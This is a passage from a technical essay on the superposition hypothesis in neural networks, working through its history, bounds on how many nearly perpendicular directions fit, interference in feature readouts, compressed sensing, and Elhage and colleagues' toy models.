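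In the notation of the hypothesis, this result has d = 300, m ≈ 2,000 and k ≤ 5. It is the closest of the earlier results to the hypothesis. But each word has a single vector, which averages over everything the word has meant in the training text. In "he straightened his tie", only the clothing sense is present, yet the vector for "tie" still includes the sense of a drawn match. The weights measure how common each sense is, whereas a feature value in a hidden state is supposed to measure what is true of the current text. The paper also did not examine whether a network reads the atoms separately.

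### From polysemantic neurons to a general hypothesis

Meanwhile, researchers had been finding neurons that each responded to unrelated things. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* traces reports of such neurons in vision models back to 2016, and cites a study of a small language model whose neurons each responded to an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns.

Olah and colleagues proposed a reason for this in 2020, based on the image classifier InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate car neuron. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, a word that both the sparse-coding and the word-sense papers had used simply for a weighted sum. They suggested that sharing frees neurons for more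 important tasks, and that a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear together.

In this case, the network had already separated cars from everything else before it mixed them with dogs. That makes it more informative than a polysemantic neuron found by itself, since a network with a neuron that responds to both cats and cars might never have learned to separate them. But this is one circuit in one network, and Olah and colleagues presented their general claims as speculative. They didn't count the features, so they could not show that the layer had fewer neurons than features.

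In 2022 Elhage and colleagues turned this explanation into a hypothesis with separate parts, including decomposability and alignment with neurons. They made sparsity the condition for sharing to be useful, and drew on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. They also trained small networks on artificial data, where they knew the features in advance and could watch superposition appear. From this they conjectured that a real network approximately simulates a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. They mention separate work by Cheung and colleagues on superposition of complete models, rather than features, in one set of weights.

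### From neurons to the residual stream

The 2020 account was about neurons, and the 2022 paper also introduces the hypothesis as the claim that a network can represent more features than it has neurons. Much of the later work is about the residual stream, where the limit is the width d. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues named the two cases in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023).

In representational superposition, the model compresses features it has already computed into fewer dimensions, so that a later part of the network can recover them. Gurnee and colleagues expect this kind in the residual stream. In computational superposition, a layer computes more features than it has neurons, so on average each neuron must help to compute several. They consider this kind harder to understand. Each neuron's non-linear function acts on the mixture of features and adds errors to the interference that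 storage already causes.

Their argument that models need computational superposition starts with how models process names. A name usually takes several tokens, so a model has to combine them before it can add facts about the person. They think GPT-3, a large model from 2020, probably stores information about more people than it has neurons, which is roughly 5 million. This is plausible, but it is an estimate of how much information the model stores, not a count of features found inside it.

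Finding MLP neurons with a single clear meaning doesn't rule out superposition in the residual stream. If the stream has d dimensions and an MLP layer has 4d neurons, the layer could compute 2d features with a separate neuron for each. No neuron would be polysemantic, but the stream would still have to hold 2d features in d dimensions. If the layer computed more than 4d features and wrote them all to the stream, there would be superposition in both the neurons and the stream.

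There were also practical reasons to study the residual stream instead of MLP layers. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle of the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model. The stream has fewer entries than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. They also hoped to reduce the problem of features whose parts are spread over several layers. Their method descends from sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field applied to images. It applies the same approach to the hidden state, but uses a simple network to compute the coefficients that sparse coding finds by optimization.

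### Which claims the earlier work made

The table compares the six claims of the hypothesis with the four earlier lines of work.

| Claim | Sparse coding of images (1996) | Word arithmetic (2013) | Word senses (2016) | Vision neurons (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features are one-dimensional | assumed | not stated | assumed | assumed |
| Contributions add | assumed, for pixels | tested on word pairs | derived and tested | assumed |
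| More features than dimensions | allowed | not claimed | yes, about 2,000 in 300 | proposed, not counted |
| Few are active at once | built into the method | not claimed | built into the method | proposed for cars and dogs |
| Directions are nearly perpendicular | not required | not claimed | not required | mentioned as a possibility |
| Later layers read the features | not addressed | not addressed | not addressed | proposed |

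The toy-models paper was the first of these works to make all six claims together. Near-perpendicularity and reading by later layers have the least support from before 2020, because images and word vectors can be sums of features whether or not any network uses them that way. Sparsity has less independent support than its long history suggests. Olshausen and Field penalised large coefficients, and Arora and colleagues allowed at most five atoms per word, so both methods would have returned a sparse description of almost any data. The descriptions also matched something outside the method, such as the cells of the visual cortex or the senses of a word, which counts in their favour.

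## How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

A d-dimensional space can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a weighted sum of such directions equals zero, taking its dot product with any one of them removes all the other terms, so that direction's weight must be zero. None of the directions is therefore a combination of the others, and a d-dimensional space can hold at most d vectors with that property.

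Elhage and colleagues point out that far more directions fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. They give the number as exp(d), citing the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) gives bounds by which a plane still holds only two directions, and ordinary space three, with a tolerance of δ = 0.1. The extra room appears only in high dimensions, and the amount depends very strongly on δ.

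### Counting with random directions

The simplest argument is to choose directions at random and show that large overlaps are rare. Lecture notes from the University of Washington set each coordinate to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin flip. Every vector then has length 1, so the dot product of any two is the cosine of the angle between them.

This dot product is a sum of d terms, each +1/d or −1/d with equal probability, so its average is 0. Each term has variance 1/d², so the sum has variance 1/d and a typical size of 1/√d. When d = 4,096, the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016, so the two directions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular.

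Much larger overlaps are possible but extremely unlikely. For a cosine of 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions, the two sets of coin flips would have to agree in 55% of the coordinates. A standard bound on coin flips, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

chance that a pair's cosine exceeds δ in size ≤ 2 exp(−dδ²/2),

which is about 1 in 390 million here.

A set of m directions contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that break the tolerance is at most m(m − 1) exp(−dδ²/2). This is below 1 as long as m is no more than exp(dδ²/4). If the average number of bad pairs is below 1, some draws must have none at all, so a set of about

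m = exp(dδ²/4)

nearly perpendicular directions exists. For d = 4,096 and δ = 0.1, the exponent is 10.24 and m is roughly 28,000, almost seven times the number of dimensions. For δ = 0.2, the exponent is 40.96 and m is about 6 × 10¹⁷.

These figures are guaranteed minimums, and the true maximum may be much higher. We can raise them by drawing too many directions and then deleting one from each pair that is too far from perpendicular. If we draw M directions, we expect to delete at most M² exp(−dδ²/2) of them, and the best choice of M leaves exp(dδ²/2)/4 directions. At δ = 0.1, this raises the guarantee from 28,000 to about 196 million.

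### "Exponentially many" at a given tolerance

The exponent in the first formula, exp(dδ²/4), contains the square of δ, so doubling the tolerance δ raises the count to the fourth power, while doubling the width d squares it. The table lists the counts from this formula for the widths of three models.

| Width d | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (GPT-2 small) | 2 | 7 | 2,200 |
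| 4,096 (Llama 2 7B) | 13 | 28,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 12,288 (GPT-3) | 2,200 | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁵³ |

Where an entry is smaller than d, the argument is useless, because the d coordinate axes are already perpendicular.

"Exponentially many" describes how the count grows with d when δ is fixed, not the count for any particular model. The University of Washington notes, for example, prove that exponentially many directions fit with angles between about 88 and 92 degrees. But the formula guarantees only three such directions in 4,096 dimensions, and it guarantees more directions than there are coordinate axes only above a width of about 34,000. UC Irvine's *Homework 6* (2022) includes the condition "for large n", where n is the dimension. Papers on language models often leave out both the condition and the tolerance. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) states that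 the number of almost orthogonal vectors grows exponentially with dimension, and infers that a model can store vastly more features with fairly low interference. Whether that follows at a realistic width depends on how much overlap counts as low, which depends on how many features are active at once.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma and simulations

In the version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma that Luisto uses, a linear map can bring any N points into d dimensions and change each squared distance between them by at most a fraction ε, provided that d is greater than 8 ln(N)/ε². Course notes from NTUA, a technical university in Athens, apply the lemma to vectors along the axes of a much larger space. The map roughly preserves the lengths of these perpendicular vectors and the distances between them, so the angles between them stay close to 90 degrees.

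However, the lemma gives a much weaker guarantee than the random argument. If squared distances can change by ε, cosines can reach about 2ε, so δ = 0.1 requires ε of about 0.05. The count then grows roughly as exp(dδ²/32), which for d = 4,096 guarantees fewer than four directions. Luisto calculates that at this tolerance the lemma guarantees more directions than dimensions only once the width reaches about 30,000. The guarantee is weak because the lemma must hold for every possible set of points, while here we only need perpendicular vectors to stay nearly perpendicular.

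Luisto also searched for good arrangements by computer. One method drew random vectors and discarded the worst, another projected perpendicular vectors from a larger space, and a third started with random vectors and moved them apart step by step, as if they repelled each other. The best arrangement of 8,000 directions in 2,048 dimensions had no overlap larger than 0.0525. At that tolerance, the random argument's bound, exp(dδ²/4), guarantees only four directions. The random argument can therefore greatly underestimate how many directions fit at small tolerances. Luisto does not claim that the arrangements found are the best possible.

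### How much overlap is unavoidable

Finding the exact maximum is closely related to packing spheres in high dimensions, which mathematicians have solved in only a few cases. Giving each direction its own patch of the sphere's surface and calculating how many patches fit gives a crude upper limit, but this method works badly in high dimensions. For exactly perpendicular directions in 768 dimensions, Luisto's version of the calculation gives about 10¹¹⁷, while the correct maximum is 768.

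Adding up the overlaps gives a more useful limit. Shi and colleagues state that for m directions of length 1 in d dimensions, with m greater than d,

sum of squared dot products over all pairs ≥ m(m − d)/d,

where the sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. We can prove this with a d-by-d table. For each pair of coordinates a and b, multiply coordinate a by coordinate b within every direction, and add up the m products. The squared entries of this table have the same sum as the squared dot products, including the dot product of each direction with itself. The diagonal entries add up to m, because every direction has length 1. If d numbers add up to m, their squares add up to at least m²/d, and the other entries can only increase the total. Each direction's dot product with itself contributes 1, so subtracting m leaves m²/d − m, which is m(m − d)/d.

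We can check the formula with five directions in a plane that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees (cosine 0.309) and two others at 144 degrees (cosine −0.809). The squared cosines for one direction add up to 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 1.5, so the total for all five is 7.5. The formula gives the same minimum, 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, so no arrangement of five directions in a plane has a smaller total.

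The largest overlap must be at least as large as the root mean square. Dividing the total by the m(m − 1) ordered pairs and taking the square root therefore gives

largest overlap ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))),

which is known as the Welch bound. An arrangement reaches it only if it has the smallest possible total and every pair overlaps by the same amount, as Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, explain. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane satisfy both conditions, with overlaps of 0.5. The pentagon satisfies only the first. Its worst overlap is 0.809, while the Welch bound is 0.612.

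The Welch bound is a serious restriction when the tolerance δ is very small. For d = 4,096 and δ = 0.01, it allows at most 6,936 directions, less than twice the number of dimensions. But however large m gets, the minimum overlap it requires never rises above 1/√d, or about 0.016 here, so it sets no limit on the count at δ = 0.1. For larger tolerances, Engels and colleagues cite a result by Noga Alon that caps the number of directions at exp(C d δ² log(1/δ)), for some constant C. The exponent in the random argument therefore has nearly the right form, but we can't calculate the cap because C is unknown.

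Random directions are also close to optimal on average. For 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the root mean square overlap is about 0.0156 if we choose them at random, and no arrangement can bring it below 0.0144. Arranging them carefully mainly reduces the largest overlaps. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that builds artificial hidden states from known features, starts with random directions and pushes them apart, but reports that in wide spaces the random directions were already nearly perpendicular.

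Small overlaps still add up when there are this many directions. In the same example, a direction's squared overlaps with all the others sum to at least 5.8 on average, while its dot product with itself is 1. If every feature were active, with values of +1 or −1 at random, the typical interference in a reading would be more than twice as large as the signal.

### Fitting directions is not yet storing information

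Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes fitting many nearly perpendicular directions into a space from recovering a sparse signal stored along them. The two differ because near-perpendicularity concerns pairs of directions, while a hidden state is a sum of several.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues show how two such sums can coincide by storing colours in a plane, with red, green and blue pointing 120 degrees apart. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount of each changes nothing. A dark red with one third red and no green or blue therefore has the same vector as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. No decoder can distinguish them, even though the three directions are spread as widely as a plane allows. If at most two of the three can be active, every vector corresponds to only one colour, but the model can no longer represent salmon or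 white.

When m is greater than d, some weighted sum of the directions always comes to zero, but if the directions are nearly perpendicular, any such sum must involve many of them. If no overlap is larger than 0.1, each other term in the sum can cancel at most a tenth of the term with the largest weight, so there must be at least ten others. Two different combinations of at most five active features each therefore cannot produce the same state, because their difference would involve at most ten directions. This guarantees only that the states differ, and reading the features back from them is a separate problem.

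The precision of the numbers sets another limit. With perfect precision, one dimension could store any number of binary features: the first adds 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and every combination gives a different total. Real coordinates have a limited range and some noise or rounding. If each lies between −R and R, and two values must differ by at least g to be distinguishable, Shi and colleagues give the maximum number of distinguishable states as

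(1 + 2R/g)ᵈ.

If each coordinate has 256 distinguishable values, it carries 8 bits, so a 4,096-dimensional state carries 32,768 bits. The state can therefore hold at most 32,768 binary features that may occur in any combination.

Sparse features need far fewer bits. Specifying which 100 of 6 × 10¹⁷ features are active takes about 5,400 bits, so precision alone doesn't rule out having that many features. But Llama 2 7B, with a width of 4,096, has only about 7 billion weights, far too few for it to learn a separate vector for each feature. A shortage of directions is therefore unlikely to limit a model of this size if it can tolerate overlaps of 0.2.

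### When each feature needs several dimensions

The count changes if a feature occupies a plane or a larger subspace instead of a line. In the appendix to their paper, Engels and colleagues call two subspaces nearly perpendicular if no unit vector in one has a dot product larger than δ, in size, with any unit vector in the other. To build subspaces of D dimensions, they take nearly perpendicular directions and divide them into groups of D. The overlaps between two groups can add up to roughly D times the overlap of a single pair, so the original directions have to be about D times closer to perpendicular. The guaranteed number of subspaces is then about

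(1/D) exp(C d δ²/D²)

for some constant C. This is still exponential in d, but dividing by D² is costly. If we combine their construction with the formula exp(dδ²/4), 4,096 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.2 guarantee only about 600 planes, compared with 6 × 10¹⁷ lines. Yet 2,048 exactly perpendicular planes fit in the same space, so this guarantee is clearly far too low.

Engels and colleagues' upper bound, exp(C(d − D) δ² log(1/δ)), hardly changes when D is small, and they acknowledge that it is far from their lower bound. They argue that if the lower bound is close to the truth, there is strong pressure for models to fit each feature into as few dimensions as possible. They add that the calculation assumes every feature needs all D dimensions, while many features in a real model may need only one.

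## How a feature is read back from the shared space

When features share space, the dot product of the residual stream vector with a readout direction usually gives a feature's value plus an error. The error depends on the width d, the number of active features k, and whether the readout has to work for every possible input or only for ordinary ones.

### Signal and interference

Suppose the features are binary, every feature direction has length 1, and we read each feature along its own direction. The general formula for a readout then reduces to

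reading = (1 if i is active, otherwise 0) + the sum of vᵢ · vⱼ over the other active features j.

The first part is the signal and the second is the interference. Shi and colleagues add a third term for anything in the hidden state that the list of features leaves out.

For example, let the direction for "French" have an overlap of 0.05 with "question", −0.02 with "polite" and 0.04 with "about dogs". A polite French question about dogs gives a French reading of 1 + 0.05 − 0.02 + 0.04 = 1.07. The same question in English gives 0.07. Any threshold between these two numbers separates the texts, although the correct readings are 1 and 0.

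A different readout can remove the error. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the feature directions for "cat" and "happy" are 60 degrees apart, yet the readout (0, 1.15) gives "cat" exactly. Each readout only needs to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions.

The adjusted readout is 15% longer than the cat direction, so it amplifies anything else that lies along it by 15%. If the cat and happy directions were only 10 degrees apart, the readout would have to be 5.8 times as long as the cat direction. A readout can be exactly perpendicular to at most d − 1 independent directions, so it can correct for a few nearby features but not for a million.

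Garg and colleagues apply the same distinction to sparse autoencoders, which learn one vector for reading each feature and another for writing it. Researchers had been unsure which vector was the feature's "true" direction, but if features are stored and read linearly, both are legitimate and they need not agree.

### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

We can estimate the interference for a realistic width by choosing the directions at random. Suppose the residual stream has d = 4,096 dimensions and stores m = 1,000,000 features, and each text activates k of them at random. We count a feature as present if its reading exceeds 0.5.

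Each active feature adds its overlap with the readout, which has a typical size of 1/√d = 1/64 and is as likely to be negative as positive. Such terms partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so their sum grows with the square root of their number:

typical interference ≈ √(k/d).

With k = 20, the typical size of the interference is about 0.07. An absent feature crosses the threshold only if its interference reaches seven times that size, and the chance of this is about 4 in 10 trillion under a normal distribution. With a million features to read, a false detection happens in about one text in two million.

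With k = 100 active features, the typical interference is 0.16, and the threshold is only 3.2 times as large. The chance that an absent feature exceeds the threshold rises to about 1 in 1,500, so among a million absent features, about 670 would be wrongly read as present.

| Active features | Typical interference | Absent features read as present | Present features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | almost never | almost never |
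| 50 | 0.11 | about 3 | 1 in 8,000 texts |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 700 | 1 in 15 texts |

When k = 100 features are present, seven out of every eight features that the readout marks as present are actually absent, yet it hardly ever misses a present one. False positives are so much more common than misses because there are 10,000 times as many absent features as present ones. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) bounds the two kinds of error separately for this reason. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces the false positives to fewer than one on average, but the readout then misses about five of the 100 present features.

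Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate how wide a random code must be for all the readings to be right at once. With a threshold of 0.5, the width is about

d ≈ 8k ln m,

so 4,096 dimensions can handle about 37 active features out of a million. Choosing the best threshold for each k raises this to about 60. The formulas hold in the limit of large k and m, but the normal distribution gives similar figures at this size.

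Vompa's guarantee also covers graded features, with values between −1 and 1. For any one set of k active features, all m readings come within ε of the true values, except with probability q, if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/q).

For k = 20, ε = 0.5 and q = 1%, this requires about 3,100 dimensions. Vompa also ran 40,000 simulated trials for each of many combinations of d, m and k, with widths up to 512. The normal approximation matched the observed failure rate closely when failures were rare. The simulations could measure failure rates down to about 0.25%, so a figure like one in two million is an extrapolation.

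The essay *some costs of superposition* derives a limit of k < d/(8 ln m) by assuming that the typical overlap between two directions is about as large as the worst. A commenter objected that the typical overlap is only 1/√d, which would change the limit to k < d, and the essay's author came to agree that the assumption fails for large m. However, the two limits apply to different tasks. At k = d, the interference in a single reading is as large as the signal. Reading all million features at once requires a threshold that works despite the largest of a million random errors, and the formula of Li and colleagues then gives the essay's original limit of 37.

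Interference also limits how many levels of a graded feature can be distinguished. The essay estimates this number by dividing the largest feature value by the noise. With the corrected overlap, this gives √(d/k), or about 14 levels for k = 20 and 6 for k = 100. Graded features therefore become more like binary ones in a crowded space. Rescaling the hidden state, as a transformer does before each layer, doesn't help because, as Vompa points out, it multiplies the signal and the interference by the same factor.

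### What a nonlinearity adds

A neuron can apply the threshold. It subtracts 0.5 from the reading and passes the result through a ReLU, so its output is 0 for every absent feature whose interference stays below 0.5. A present feature gives an output of about 0.5 instead of 1, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues double the output to restore the value. Elhage and colleagues had included a constant of this kind in their toy models, partly because a negative constant lets the network discard small amounts of noise. For graded features, the subtraction also erases weak signals, such as a feature with a true value of 0.3.

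The ReLU makes a large difference by one common measure, the share of variance explained. Shi and colleagues show that if m features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, linear readouts can explain at most d/m of their variance on average. In the example with a million features, that is 0.4%, even though a single neuron in the next layer could apply a threshold to the same reading and detect a feature almost without error when k = 20. The linear readout scores poorly because each feature is absent from 99.998% of texts, and on those texts the readout returns interference of about 0.07 where the right answer is 0. Its mean squared error is therefore about 0.005, while the feature's variance is only 0.00002.

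The smallest case of this bound is the earlier pair of opposite features in one dimension, where A adds 1 and B subtracts 1. Here d/m is one half, which is why the best linear decoder had an R² of only 0.5. It estimates A as half the hidden value plus a constant. Halving the value reduces the error that B causes, but it also halves the response to A.

Two ReLUs can decode the features by sign. ReLU(h) reads A and ReLU(−h) reads B, with errors only when both are active. Shi and colleagues compare this with reserving the dimension for A and always reporting B as absent. If each feature is active with probability p, the total mean squared error is p when the dimension is reserved and 2p² when it is shared. For p = 1%, these errors are 0.01 and 0.0002.

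Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane work in a similar way. Each pair has a dot product of −0.5, so if only feature A is active, with value t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU removes the negative ones, and the result is exact for any t. The readings become less accurate when more features are active:

| Values of A, B and C | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
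| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row the three contributions cancel, as in the colour example, and no decoder could recover the values. In the third row the ReLU loses B, but the hidden state still contains the information. Every combination that produces this hidden state has the form (1 + s, 0.4 + s, s). If values cannot be negative, the combination with the smallest sum has s = 0, which is the correct answer. A decoder that searches for the smallest sum can therefore recover the values here, although one layer of ReLUs does not.

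### Searching for the sparsest explanation

Searches of this kind are the subject of compressed sensing. Here the unknowns are the m feature values, of which at most k are non-zero, and the measurements are the d coordinates of the hidden state. The standard decoder, called basis pursuit, considers all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed hidden state and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. By a classical result that Garg and colleagues quote, suitable directions allow it to recover every such list exactly with a width of order

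k log(m/k).

The proof has to show that no two different lists of at most k active features produce the same hidden state. If two did, their difference would involve at most 2k features, whose contributions would add up to zero. This can't happen if the squared length of any weighted sum of at most 2k feature vectors stays close to the sum of the squared feature values. This requirement is called the restricted isometry property, and Vompa cites a theorem that basis pursuit finds the right list if the deviation is less than 41%.

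Random directions have this property if d is large enough. For any particular 2k features, the chance that some combination of them violates the limit shrinks exponentially as d grows. There are roughly (em/2k)²ᵏ ways to choose 2k features from m, and the logarithm of that number is of order k log(m/k). Once d exceeds a suitable multiple of k log(m/k), the chances of a violation add up to a small total over all the choices, so a random set of directions probably satisfies the limit for every choice.

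Li and colleagues cite a result that, for typical inputs with non-negative values and no noise, basis pursuit needs about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions to recover k active features out of m. With a million features and k = 100, that is about 1,800 dimensions. The 4,096-dimensional state in the earlier example therefore contains enough information to identify all 100 active features, even though a threshold of 0.5 produces 700 false ones.

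A transformer layer can't carry out such a search in one step, but other algorithms approach the answer over repeated steps. One of them, matching pursuit, finds the feature with the strongest reading, subtracts its contribution from the hidden state, and then reads again without that interference. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative decoders of this general type, but says that nobody knows how much language models use this ability.

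Vompa also tested whether repeated reading helps an outside observer. It replaced the hidden states at one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B with reconstructions from three kinds of sparse autoencoder, each allowed 32 active features. A standard single-step autoencoder raised the model's prediction loss by 0.10, and one based on matching pursuit raised it by 0.04. An autoencoder that adjusts all its estimates together raised it by 0.13 after 16 rounds. Vompa attributes the difference to a few of the model's feature values being much larger than the rest, which favors matching pursuit because it removes the largest first. The result doesn't show that the model itself reads features this way.

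### One linear readout for every input

Garg and colleagues ask how wide the hidden state must be when each feature has one fixed readout and there is no search. They allow any feature and readout directions, but require every reading to be within ε of the true value for all inputs with at most k of the m features active and feature values between −1 and 1. They prove that a width of order k² log m is enough, and that a width of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary. Apart from logarithmic factors, the required width grows with k², whereas for sparse recovery it grows only in proportion to k.

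The upper bound has a short proof. Read each feature along its own direction, and choose directions whose overlaps are all smaller than ε/k. Even if every active feature pushes a reading the same way, the total interference is less than k × ε/k = ε. Random directions achieve overlaps below δ once d is about 4 ln(m)/δ², and substituting ε/k for δ gives

d ≈ 4k² ln(m)/ε².

The lower bound is harder to prove because the readouts may differ from the feature directions. The feature directions may then all point nearly the same way, as in the construction with long shared vectors, so proving that some of them must overlap isn't enough. The proof instead uses the m-by-m table of products rᵢ · vⱼ, where entry (i, j) is the amount by which feature j changes the reading of feature i. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the rank of the table is at most d.

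We call an off-diagonal entry large if its absolute value exceeds ε/k. No row can contain 2k large entries. If one did, at least k of them would have the same sign, and an input with exactly k of the corresponding features active would make the reading of the row's own feature, which is absent, wrong by more than ε.

Large entries are therefore rare, so we can find a big group of features that barely affect one another's readings. If we link two features whenever either has a large effect on the other's reading, there are fewer than 2km links. Turán's theorem, a result about networks with few links, guarantees a group of at least m/(4k + 1) features with no links among them. For a million features and k = 20, the group has more than 12,000 members.

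The part of the table that belongs to this group has entries near 1 on the diagonal and no larger than ε/k elsewhere, so it is close to an identity matrix, and such a matrix can't have a very low rank. If the off-diagonal entries of an r-by-r table with ones on the diagonal are at most 1/r in size, it has full rank, as *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) notes. Larger entries allow a lower rank, but the theorem of Noga Alon that also limits the number of nearly perpendicular directions says how much lower. With entries of up to δ, the rank is at least of order

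log(r) / (δ² log(1/δ)).

Putting in δ = ε/k and r = m/(4k + 1) gives the lower bound on d.

The theorem applies only when the tolerance ε exceeds √5 × k³ᐟ²/√m, which is 0.2 for a million features and k = 20. A condition like this is unavoidable, because m dimensions are always enough, however large k is. The lower bound also contains an unspecified constant, so we can use it to work out how the width must grow but not how many dimensions a particular model needs.

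The width required grows quadratically with k, the number of features active at once. For a fixed k, however, the total number of features can still grow exponentially with the width. Garg and colleagues take this as theoretical support for superposition.

### Thresholds and the quadratic law

Arguably, a layer only has to detect whether a binary feature is present, not recover its value to within ε. Garg and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, in which each binary feature has its own readout and threshold, and the reading must exceed the threshold exactly when the feature is present. For k below √m, the necessary width is again of order (k²/log k) log(m/k).

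The proof is nearly the same. We can rescale each readout so that a feature contributes exactly 1 to its own reading. Its threshold must then lie between 0 and 1, because the reading must exceed it when only that feature is active but not when nothing is active. If too many other features affect the reading by more than about 1/k, some k of them shift it in the same direction. Together they can raise an absent feature's reading above the threshold or lower a present feature's reading below it.

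The result extends to neurons, because adding a constant to a reading and applying an increasing function such as a ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, though it can make them equal. A plain readout with a threshold could therefore replace any neuron that separates "present" from "absent".

This is consistent with the opposite pair, where the ReLU lets one dimension store two features but doesn't change how the required width grows with k. The pair can be read back correctly for every input with at most one active feature, so it satisfies the threshold theorem for k = 1. A linear readout can't do this because it has to return each feature's value, and if its response to A is close to 1, its response to B is close to −1 instead of 0.

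### Every input or typical inputs

The quadratic law also seems to contradict the threshold example with a million features, where a width of about 8k ln m was enough. With a tolerance of 0.5, the upper bound of Garg and colleagues is 16k² ln m. For k = 20, this is about 88,000 dimensions, compared with 2,200 in the example. For k = 100, it is 2.2 million, which is more than one dimension per feature, so the bound is not useful there.

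Both calculations are correct. The example assumed that the active features were chosen at random, so their overlaps with any given readout had mixed signs and largely cancelled, and the total grew like √k. The theorem covers every set of k features, including sets whose overlaps all have the same sign, for which the total grows like k. The total then stays below a fixed threshold only if each overlap shrinks like 1/k. Random overlaps have a typical size of 1/√d, so the width d has to grow like k².

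A small number of active features can make an absent feature look present. In the example with 4,096 dimensions and a million features, the eight features whose directions overlap most with that of a typical feature each have an overlap of about 0.07, which adds up to roughly 0.56. A text with only those eight active would cause this error, although texts with 20 randomly chosen features almost never cause one.

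Ivanitskiy and colleagues study neurons with a ReLU and a suitable constant. They prove that if each feature is active at random and the directions are evenly spread with small overlaps, the neurons identify the active features correctly with high probability as long as the expected number of active features is well below d/log m. They also prove that if the neurons must succeed on every input, the limit on the number of active features is of order √d for the directions they study, or slightly less for random ones.

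One example, small enough to check by hand, has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, with an overlap of exactly 1/7 or −1/7 between every pair. With three active features, the readout is at most 3/7 for an absent feature and at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7 for a present one, so a threshold between those values always works. With more than three, whether the readout works depends on which features are active. With four, the readout can reach 4/7 for an absent feature and fall to 1 − 3/7 = 4/7 for a present one, so no threshold is safe for every combination. Yet a threshold of 6/7 perfectly identifies one particular set of six active features.

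Features occur together in patterns in a language model's inputs, which are neither random nor the worst possible. Training can adapt the directions to those patterns, as in the small network that gave "December" and "Christmas" overlapping directions. This makes features easier to read in ordinary texts than random directions would, but may make them harder to read in unusual ones. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", which a reader should understand even though the two ideas rarely occur together. If a model had given them opposing directions for that reason, each would weaken the reading of the other in that phrase. The k² law may also allow for combinations of features that no text produces. To find out how much of the law applies to a real model, we would need to know which features that model has and which of them occur together.

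## When training makes features share dimensions

In the toy-models paper, Elhage and colleagues could record exactly when features ended up sharing dimensions, because they had made up the features themselves.

### The toy model

Each input is a list x of m feature values. A value is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the other values. We will write p for the probability that a feature is active, so sparse features have a small p. The network multiplies x by a matrix W with d rows and m columns, which produces a hidden state of only d numbers. Column i of W is the direction of feature i. The network then tries to rebuild the input:

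x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of the hidden state with every feature direction, so the readout directions are the same as the feature directions. The list b contains one adjustable constant per feature. Training changes W and b to reduce

loss = average of I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + … + Iₘ(xₘ − x′ₘ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i counts.

This setup assumes much of the superposition hypothesis, including one-dimensional features and additive storage, but it doesn't require features to share dimensions. Training could instead give d features perpendicular directions and set all the other columns of W to zero.

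The network had five dimensions for 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were dense, it stored the five most important along perpendicular directions and did not store the rest. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and eventually all the stored features shared dimensions. A version without the ReLU stored only the top five, however sparse the features were.

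Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with five features and two dimensions, which is small enough to draw. With dense features, it stored the two most important ones at right angles. When each feature was active 20% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At 10%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

### Why sparsity changes the outcome

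For the version without a ReLU, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks. The loss behaves like

sum of Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + sum over pairs i ≠ j of Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features at full length, and the second grows as their directions overlap. With two equally important features and one dimension, storing one feature and dropping the other gives a loss of 1. Storing both at full length in opposite directions gives 0 + 2 = 2, because the second sum counts the pair once in each order. No choice of lengths brings the loss below 1, so sharing the dimension doesn't lower the linear network's loss.

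With a ReLU, two features that point in opposite directions are misread only when both are active, and this becomes very rare as p, the probability that a feature is active, falls.

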